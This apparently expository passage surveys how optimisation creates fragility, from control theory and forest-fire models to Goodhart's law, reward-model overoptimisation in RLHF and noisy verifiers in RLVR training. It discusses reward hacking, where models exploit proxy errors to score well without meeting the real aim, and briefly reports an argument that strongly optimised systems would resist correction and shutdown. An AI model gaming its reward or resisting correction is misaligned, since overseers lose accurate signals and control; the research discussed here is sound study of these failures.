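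If *q* and σ are both 60, *f* and *d* are both 10. With the whole state measured, the feedback is stable for every *m* above 0.2. With the filter in the loop, stability depends on the roots of

*s*⁴ + 16*s*³ + 66*s*² + [16 + 200(*m* − 1)]*s* + [1 − 100(*m* − 1)] = 0.

The system is stable only if all four roots have negative real parts, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The last coefficient reaches zero at *m* = 1.01, so a command that works just over 1% more strongly than expected makes the system unstable. The full stability test shows that the system also becomes unstable if *m* falls below about 0.93, although the coefficients stay positive down to 0.92.

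The general upper limit is 1 + 1/(*df*), and the fragility comes from the product *df*. The filter predicts the effect of each command. When the real effect is slightly larger, the filter treats the surplus as a disturbance and multiplies it by *d*, and the feedback multiplies the result by *f*. Both gains always exceed 4, so no choice of *q* and σ lets this system tolerate an increase of more than about 6%. Larger values of *q* and σ make the margin smaller, although Doyle noted that engineers had often used them hoping to make designs less sensitive.

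*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) points out that each LQG design tolerates some modelling error. Doyle showed that no single tolerance holds for all of them, so engineers have to test each design. The problem also occurs in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that pure LQG designs for the LIGO detectors had unacceptable margins, while the existing hand-tuned controller met the requirements.

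The guarantee for full-state feedback has limits too. Holmberg's *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* discusses an example in which such a controller tolerates only arbitrarily small changes in the system itself, as opposed to the strength of its commands. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee disappears when the controller acts at fixed time steps instead of continuously.

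### What a wider margin costs

Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were more noise than there really is. In the example, the designer can add fictitious noise to *x*₂, the variable that the command acts on. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise, so the average cost rises.

| Strength of fictitious noise | Tolerable increase in command strength | Tolerable decrease | Average cost if the model is right |
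|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% | 8,000 |
| 3 | 2% | 10% | 8,310 |
| 8 | 3% | 13% | 8,830 |
| 99 | 9% | 26% | 13,050 |

Doubling the upward tolerance worsens performance by only 4%, but raising it to 9% worsens performance by 63%, and even a 9% tolerance is far below the usual standard for aircraft. This system is hard to control well from one measurement.

Errors in data make matters worse, as they did for the investor whose holdings depended on small differences in estimated returns. Lee and colleagues studied a similar two-variable system in which the designer has to learn the strength of the command from *N* recorded runs. They set the sensor noise and the penalty on commands to the same value, *r*. For small *r*, they proved that the extra cost of not knowing the system exactly is at least proportional to

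1/(*N* × *r*^(3/2)),

whatever learning method the designer uses, once there are enough runs. Making *r* a hundred times smaller therefore means that the designer needs a thousand times as many runs to keep the extra cost down, even though the best achievable cost hardly changes. Better sensors make the problem harder because they lead to more aggressive controllers. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but say that similar sensitivity occurs more generally in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

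Learning by trial and error does not avoid the problem if it minimises the same cost function. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) discusses a fixed-time-step version of Doyle's example with much larger values of *q* and σ. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the command's effect is 0.07% stronger than expected, and a learning method that found the optimum would arrive at the same controller.

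### A forest planted for the usual fires

John Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later argued that this kind of brittleness is common in systems shaped by design or evolution. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates the idea with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands at a site, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold trees afterwards.

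If a forester plants at random, the yield peaks when about 59% of the sites hold trees. Above that density, most of the trees form one connected cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. Carlson and Doyle instead added one tree at a time, always at the site that most increased the expected yield, given that sparks fell mostly in one corner. This produced compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with a yield above 90%.

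The firebreaks were close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best spacing for a simplified version. Let *p* be the density of sparks at some place and *s* the area of the patch there, as a share of the forest. The expected fire loss is *p* × *s*, and smaller patches need more firebreaks, which take up an area proportional to 1/√*s*. Minimising

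*p* × *s* + 2*c*/√*s*

gives *s* = (*c*/*p*)^(2/3), where *c* depends on the width of the firebreaks. If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one place than in another, the patches there should be 100 times larger.

Rare sparks therefore cause large fires. For a wide range of spark patterns, fire sizes follow a power law, which makes very large fires much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size are about 32 times as common as fires above ten times that size. The ratio was about 10 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations and is only about 3 in records of real forest fires, so the model does not describe real forests well. Carlson and Doyle say that it has little to do with forest management.

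An optimal design can perform much worse when disturbances don't follow the expected pattern. Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as frequent in one half of a forest as in the other, and the best design divides the risky half into 500 patches, each 0.1% of the forest, and the safe half into five patches of 10% each. The expected fire loss is 0.11% of the forest. If the same number of sparks falls evenly over both halves, the expected loss rises to about 5%, 46 times as much.

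Even a single tree growing in a firebreak can join two of the large patches, so that a spark in either burns 20% of the forest. Carlson and Doyle note that random forests do not have this weakness, since moving one tree does not change the distribution of fires. They add that engineers often give up some of the peak yield to allow for such flaws.

Newman and colleagues objected that maximising the average yield is a questionable goal even if the sparks follow the expected pattern and the firebreaks have no gaps, because it accepts occasional disasters. They replaced the yield with a risk-averse measure,

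(1 − *s*)^α / α,

in which lower values of α penalise large fires more heavily, and α = 1 gives the original problem. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 at α = 1 to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. In return, large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. The price could be higher in other models.

They also conjectured that the risk-averse forest would be less vulnerable to gaps in firebreaks and changes in the spark pattern, because its largest patches are smaller. The forest with two halves is only weak evidence for this. All three designs in the table use the same total area of firebreaks.

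| Design | Patch size in risky half | Patch size in safe half | Expected loss, usual sparks | Expected loss, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average yield | 0.1% | 10% | 0.11% | 5.1% |
| Risk-averse, α = −5 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.11% | 3.8% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

Risk aversion has almost no downside here, but it removes only a quarter of the loss from a changed spark pattern, because the risk-averse forester still believes that sparks in the safe half are rare and only dislikes their consequences more. Equal patches protect fully against this change, but they triple the usual fire loss.

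The agronomist could have found her formula's faults by testing it on new fields and reduced them by collecting more data. Neither step would help the forester, because testing the design against more sparks from the usual pattern would confirm the expected loss of 0.11%, and a longer record of past fires would lead to the same firebreaks. To get a different forest, the forester has to change the goal or the conditions the design must withstand, as worst-case design methods do.

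### Bode's integral

These examples suggest a general law that robustness in one respect always has to be paid for in another. Feedback control has an exact result of this kind, which the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. Let *L* be the combined response of the controller and the system it controls. At each frequency ω, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by the sensitivity

|*S*| = 1/|1 + *L*|.

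A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, while a value above 1 means that feedback amplifies it. The largest value also measures fragility, because its inverse is the distance between the loop's response and the point at which the system becomes unstable. If *L* falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, every stabilising controller satisfies

∫ ln|*S*| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions),

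where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a system that is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies requires an equal increase, on the logarithmic scale, at others. Unstable systems need more amplification than reduction.

Feedback cannot change the integral of ln|*S*| over all frequencies. In *Respect the Unstable*, based on a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares this integral to dirt that an engineer can move around but never remove. He points out that real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth, and that nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. This prevents the engineer from spreading the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it does no harm, which would otherwise be possible in principle.

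Balancing a stick on a hand shows the effect. The stick falls at a rate of √(*g*/length), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. Even if the person spreads the amplification as evenly as possible, the sensitivity is about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres, which is why short sticks are so much harder to balance.

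Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its control system. He assumed that the instability grew at a rate of 6 per second and that the available bandwidth was 40 radians per second. With these values, the peak sensitivity is at least 1.7, which guarantees a phase margin of only 34°, less than the required 45°. Several design teams had argued for years about why they could not meet this requirement.

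Grauer, a NASA engineer, confirmed the general argument. Stein had chosen 40 radians per second mainly because of the X-29's structural vibrations, but Grauer found that these began at about 70. With 70 in place of 40, the guaranteed phase margin would be about 43°. In detailed models of the aircraft at its more unstable flight conditions, the phase margin was about 35°. The X-29 needed relaxed requirements, but the two aircraft still made 374 test flights.

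An exception to the integral explains the contrast in Doyle's example. For loops whose response falls off only as κ/ω, the version in *Bode Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) subtracts πκ/2 from the total. Full-state feedback in Doyle's example is such a loop, with κ = 10. The two unstable motions contribute 2π and the correction subtracts 5π, so the total is −3π, and the sensitivity does not exceed 1 at any frequency. This result requires the response to keep falling that slowly at frequencies far above the available bandwidth of real hardware.

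Adding the Kalman filter makes the response fall faster, which restores the full total of 2π. In the optimal design, the sensitivity reaches 101 for very slow disturbances, which corresponds to the tolerance of about 1% in command strength. Constant disturbances of the kind the designer assumed do not shift the measured variable, so optimising for them does little to limit this amplification. The design with fictitious noise of strength 99 has the same total of 2π, but its highest sensitivity is only 12. Bode's integral therefore fixes the total amplification without determining how fragile a design must be.

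### Whether the trade-off is a general law

Outside feedback control, the evidence for such a law is weaker. Carlson and Doyle list many systems that seem to fit the pattern. Computer networks, for example, can cope with the loss of a router but are very sensitive to software bugs. These examples illustrate the pattern but don't test it, because it is easy to find a weakness in any complex system after the fact. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) says only that Carlson and Doyle used simple models to argue that optimisation "might lead" to these features.

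In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for the pattern in three mathematical models of cell division by varying the models' parameters at random and measuring which mechanisms were most sensitive. The fragile mechanisms included targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. This shows that robustness differs between parts of the same system, but not that evolution made some parts fragile in exchange for making others robust, since an unoptimised network could also have sensitive parts.

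A system can also become more robust by adding something instead of giving something up. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and complexity in biological systems, argues that new components can help a system cope with unusual conditions and only sometimes create new vulnerabilities. A system can therefore become more complex without becoming more fragile.

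## Maximising a proxy that contains error

The forester's score was exactly right for the conditions she assumed, but often the score itself is wrong, because people can rarely measure what they want directly and optimise a proxy instead. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People usually quote this observation, now known as Goodhart's law, in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

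### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Suppose an agronomist wants high-yielding wheat but selects for height because taller plants yielded more in her trials.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. If height is the proxy for grain yield, the tallest varieties owe part of their height to things unrelated to yield, so their yields are good but less exceptional than their heights. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Height may go with yield among ordinary plants, but very tall stalks fall over in the wind. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. If fertile soil makes plants both tall and productive, a hormone that lengthens the stalks will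 not produce more grain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else exploits the proxy, such as a seed company that learns its buyer pays for height and breeds plants with long stalks and little grain.

Only the regressional variant depends on noise. The extremal variant can occur with perfectly accurate measurements, because it requires only that the relationship between the proxy and the goal change outside the familiar range. The causal and adversarial variants require neither noise nor extreme values.

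*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the first two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to overcome, because a Bayesian adjustment such as shrinkage corrects for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary plants do not reveal it.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

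Testing more wheat varieties kept raising the winner's true value because the errors were normally distributed. With other kinds of error, the winner's true value can stop rising and then fall back.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, writes the proxy as

*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. It assumes that *X* is independent of *V*, and treats optimisation as picking at random among the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold *t*. Raising *t* means optimising harder.

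*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains the proofs. The error has a light tail if the chance that it exceeds *t* + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds *t*, shrinks to zero as *t* grows. In that case, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit, provided that *V* has a finite mean and no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of *V* is thinner by more than a factor of *t*, the expected true value returns to the average for all options as *t* grows.

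Whether a very high score indicates a high true value depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of those more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. Very large errors are then so improbable that a high score usually combines a fairly large error with a fairly high true value. But if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², 64% of errors above 4 also exceed 5, and a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary option with a very large error.

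To see the size of the effect, let *V* be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error have that 1/*x*² tail for *x* above 1. An option with true value *v* passes the threshold if its error exceeds *t* − *v*. For large *t*, the chance of this is

1/(*t* − *v*)² ≈ (1/*t*²) × (1 + 2*v*/*t*).

The factor 1/*t*² is the same for every option, so selection only multiplies the weight on each true value by 1 + 2*v*/*t*. The expected true value becomes the average of *v* + 2*v*²/*t*, which is about 2/*t* because *v* averages 0 and *v*² averages 1.

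The table shows the exact values. Its last column shows what an equally strict selection would achieve if the error were normal with standard deviation 1.

| Proxy score above | Share of options that pass | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error | Expected true value, normal error, same share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0.47 | 1.48 |
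| 10 | 1.0% | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.80 |

Mild selection works about equally well in both cases. With heavy-tailed error, the true value peaks near a threshold of 3 and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. Options that pass a threshold of 10 have an average proxy score of about 20, and those that pass 100 average about 200. Someone who looked only at the proxy would think the second group was ten times better, although its true value is a tenth of the first group's.

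An error with an exponential tail lies between the two cases. If the chance of an error above *x* is e^(−*x*), the expected true value in this example levels off at 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by looking at correlations. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. If the goal has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly reflect the goal. A heavy-tailed error therefore does much less damage when a few options are far better than the rest.

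### When the error depends on the true value

If the error is independent of the true value, selection can waste effort but cannot make the average outcome worse than choosing at random would. Thomas and Kwa call independence a very strong assumption and expect real problems to violate it. For example, ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge.

A reviewer of their post objected that the usual worry about Goodhart's law is that a proxy works in familiar situations but fails in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of smiling dummies. An error that appears only in unfamiliar situations does not behave like independent noise.

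*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases in which the error depends on the true value. In the first, the two are jointly normal. If the true value varies more than the error, harder selection still raises the true value without limit, and correlation between them only changes the rate. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed. True values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and errors tend to be largest where the true value is smallest. If the error has the same 1/*x*² tail as before, options that score above 20 are worth only about 0.0025 on average, compared with 1 for options chosen at random.

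Even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, selecting for higher scores may not keep raising true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Without error, a score of 10 requires a true value ten standard deviations above the mean, whereas an option with a true value between −1 and 1 needs an error of only about five standard deviations. Nearly all very high scores therefore come from options in that range. As the score rises, the expected true value levels off at 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because options near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

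Dependence can also take the form of a systematic error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is how acceptable an answer really is and *s* is a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favour. Suppose one answer has *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0, another has *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and α is 0.7. The first scores 0.56 and the second 0.72, so optimisation chooses the worse answer even though the reward mostly measures acceptability.

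### Penalties for moving away from a starting model

Developers often adapt language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

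average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new model that gives answer *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and a starting model that gives it with probability *Q*(*x*), the divergence is the sum over all answers of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty cannot prevent the problem if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model's answers have the errors from the worked example, so that an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million answers. A new model could produce such answers once in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. Those errors average 20,000, so the average reward rises by about 20 while the average true value hardly changes. The divergence is only about

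0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.01.

By comparison, generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher reward gives a divergence of 0.19. If a model used rarer, larger errors, such as those above a million, it could get the same gain of 20 with about a seventieth of the divergence.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow as the penalty weakens, in which case the true value may rise too. They proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value.

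They also tested two openly available reward models. Rewards for ordinary text looked approximately normally distributed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. A search for text with an unusually high reward found nothing that would let a model gain much reward at a small divergence. Producing the best text it found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This suggests that the errors have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

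The method of optimisation also matters. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so no answer can become more than *n* times as likely. The model in the example made some answers 100,000 times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a class of moderately heavy tails, the reward under best-of-*n* grows no faster than a power of ln *n*, and concludes that the method avoids the severe failure possible with a divergence penalty. But limiting the proxy's growth does not ensure that the true value grows with it.

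### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers that this model had labelled, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

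The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

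"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the gold reward, which stood in for the true objective, declined less when the proxy model was larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, although the paper compared only two sizes. Penalising divergence from the initial model had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that model. The paper warned that this result might depend on its training settings.

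Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the decline, because it would make the gold reward rise steadily with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer ones tended to be better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in other reward models, suggest that the errors depend on the true value. The two explanations are compatible, because errors can come to depend on the true value when answers leave the range the proxy was trained on. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

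The four-year-old experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K*, no method can gain more than

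σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Choosing from the data is therefore like choosing the best of at most 2*M* wheat varieties, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

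Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each made possible. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for one based on √*M*. A curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is very slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

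They then repeated the experiment after randomly reversing about a third of the comparison labels, which is a form of fixed noise. The highest gold reward still grew with the amount of data in nearly the same way. The theory also gives the same growth rate with random errors, although the guaranteed gain is smaller. More data can therefore sometimes prevent a collapse even when the feedback is noisy.

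According to this theory, developers should let the permitted divergence, *K*, grow in line with ln(*pM*). Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing *K* by about 2.3. A smaller increase wastes information, and a larger one risks fitting the proxy's errors. The experiments used the gold model to find the peak, and they reweighted or selected existing answers without training a new language model. Nobody has yet shown that the rule works for reinforcement learning with human judgements.

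Gao and colleagues point out that an artificial gold model cannot reveal another source of error, the gap between people's recorded choices and what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, reports that large models rarely collapse completely and instead learn to produce answers that look good in evaluation without meeting the underlying aim. This decline is harder to notice than a falling gold score.

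### Whether optimisation needs a principled limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the optimisation of general-purpose AI should be limited. They say that training never finds the best possible model for its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what developers want, because human preferences are vague and depend on context. Whether the resulting discrepancy is harmless depends on the tail of its distribution, which nobody can measure without a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers, who therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance, should either stop training early, leaving a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

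The first two premises are hard to dispute, but an inevitable error need not have a heavy tail. Maier and colleagues expect one because a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained. Having many such aspects is not enough, because the sum of many independent, moderate errors is close to normally distributed. At least one aspect must be able to go extremely wrong, or the errors must depend on the true value. They call harmful overoptimisation a "plausible default" but acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only specific distributions.

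Stopping early can also sacrifice true value. In the worked example, keeping the top 17% of options is nearly ideal if the error has a heavy tail, but if the error is normal, it gives a true value of 1.05, compared with 1.88 for keeping the top 1%. Restricting capacity has even less support from the experiments. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimise, and that the larger language model reached its peak at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

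Developers also don't need to know the breaking point in advance if they can detect it during training. They can ask people to rate fresh answers as they go, and stop when the ratings fall. They can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into *k* such rounds would add β*d* × ln *k* to the final gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round.

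Another option is to cap the reward. If every score above 3 counted as 3 in the worked example, further optimisation would not favour the options with enormous errors, and the true value would stay at 0.84. A cap at 10 would let it fall to 0.21, so choosing the cap requires some of the same knowledge as choosing when to stop. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can distort the goal. A trading program with capped rewards would not favour a large loss over a ruinous one.

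The strongest evidence for Maier and colleagues is that ordinary testing can reveal little about rare errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from a language model. If one answer in a million had an enormous error, a sample of that size would have a 98% chance of containing none. Strong optimisation could still find such answers. A limit on divergence would not reliably exclude them, because they can raise the average reward with very little divergence.

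Maier and colleagues also argue that a capable system under strong optimisation would come to resist correction, so developers could not undo the damage after noticing it. Their argument assumes that systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, which is disputed. If the argument is right, monitoring a system and stopping when it gets worse would not be enough, and developers would need a safety margin from the start. For a system that summarises documents, whose mistakes people can see and reverse, the same margin would mainly make it less useful.

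## Noisy rewards in the training of language models

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. It may compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. Training on these marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and is now a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models.

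A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive), such as a program that passes three tests but fails on inputs the tests don't cover. It can also reject a right answer (a false negative), perhaps because the answer key writes the same fraction in another form. The effect on training depends on how often these mistakes occur and, even more, on which questions and answers they affect.

### From marks to updates

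The best-known training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question.

1. The model writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0.
3. The method turns each reward into an advantage, (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.

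If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two passing answers each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

If the verifier also passes one of the wrong answers, all three accepted answers get an advantage of 1.29, so this update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each right one. Over many updates, the outcome depends on how often the verifier repeats the mistake.

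### The threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the errors are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Let *a* be the false-negative rate and *b* the false-positive rate. A right answer then earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*,

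which statisticians call Youden's index. Subtracting the group mean does not change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into *J*/σ. If *p* is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, and η is the size of the training steps, then on average

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)².

One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because a group is informative only if it contains both right and wrong answers. The other appears because a given adjustment moves a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

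Apart from the minus sign in front, only *J* can be negative on the right-hand side. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the marks carry no information and the model drifts. If it is negative, training makes the model worse.

The threshold is easy to meet. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers to a hard question are right, and the verifier accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. About 83% of the answers it rewards are then wrong. But *J* is 0.95, and training still moves in the right direction, because the verifier rewards every right answer and only one in twenty wrong ones.

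To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small, openly available model, on 10,239 Python problems. They marked its solutions using real tests and flipped marks at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. The table gives the average share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved |
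|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of *J* in every row. The result in the last row is worse than the theory predicts, since a *J* so close to zero should have caused only slow damage. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked as wrong, adding false negatives.

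Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the "rate, not fate" of learning as long as *J* is positive. The experiment does not settle this, because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean ones when training stopped.

The equation also implies that the delay grows as the model improves. Suppose the verifier makes 10% errors of each kind, so *J* is 0.8. Cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% then takes 1.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier. Cutting it to 1% takes 2.3 times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% takes six times as long. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which magnifies the advantages. False negatives keep σ large because the verifier still rejects some right answers. In a training run of ordinary length, noise can therefore appear to have lowered the highest accuracy the model can reach.

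The same equation explains why 70% false negatives did less harm than 70% false positives. At the start, about 87% of the model's answers were wrong. A verifier that rejected all of these and most of the correct answers gave few rewards, so σ was small and learning was more than twice as fast as with 70% false positives. Late in training, false negatives should do more harm than false positives, because they keep σ from shrinking.

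Rad and colleagues show that if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model settles at a point where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on *J*, so random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning. When *J* is negative, the penalty makes the collapse less severe, but it cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

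Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that verifiers with the same error rate can affect training differently. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per group and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group, redrawing the noise each time a problem came up.

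Late in training, the average reward on 90 other problems was 0.890 without noise. It was less than one percentage point lower with up to 20% of groups inverted, and two points lower with 30%. Each setting had three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of the 90 problems.

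Whole-group inversion is an unusually mild form of noise. If every reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, each answer's distance from the group mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage is exactly reversed. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*,

where *A* is the advantage without noise. At 20% noise, the average push is 60% as strong and points the same way.

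Flipping the marks of individual answers corrupts more groups than inverting whole groups. With 10% noise, it leaves all 16 marks correct in only 19% of groups, compared with 90% for whole-group inversion. Individual flips also create false differences in groups where the answers were all right or all wrong. Inverting such a group leaves all its rewards equal, so the model correctly learns nothing from it.

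At 10% noise, the final reward was 0.883 with whole-group inversion, 0.863 when whole answers flipped separately and 0.852 when individual test results flipped separately. Runs without noise ended at 0.884. The settings with separate flips had only two runs each, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.013, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with whole-group inversion, though most of that evidence comes from single runs.

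Separate flips also did more harm to Rad and colleagues' models. With *J* at 0.7, their model improved about a quarter less than it did with clean training, while Plesner and colleagues' model improved 5% to 8% less with *J* at 0.8. Training length may explain part of the difference. Plesner and colleagues' clean runs had already peaked, which gave the noisy runs time to catch up.

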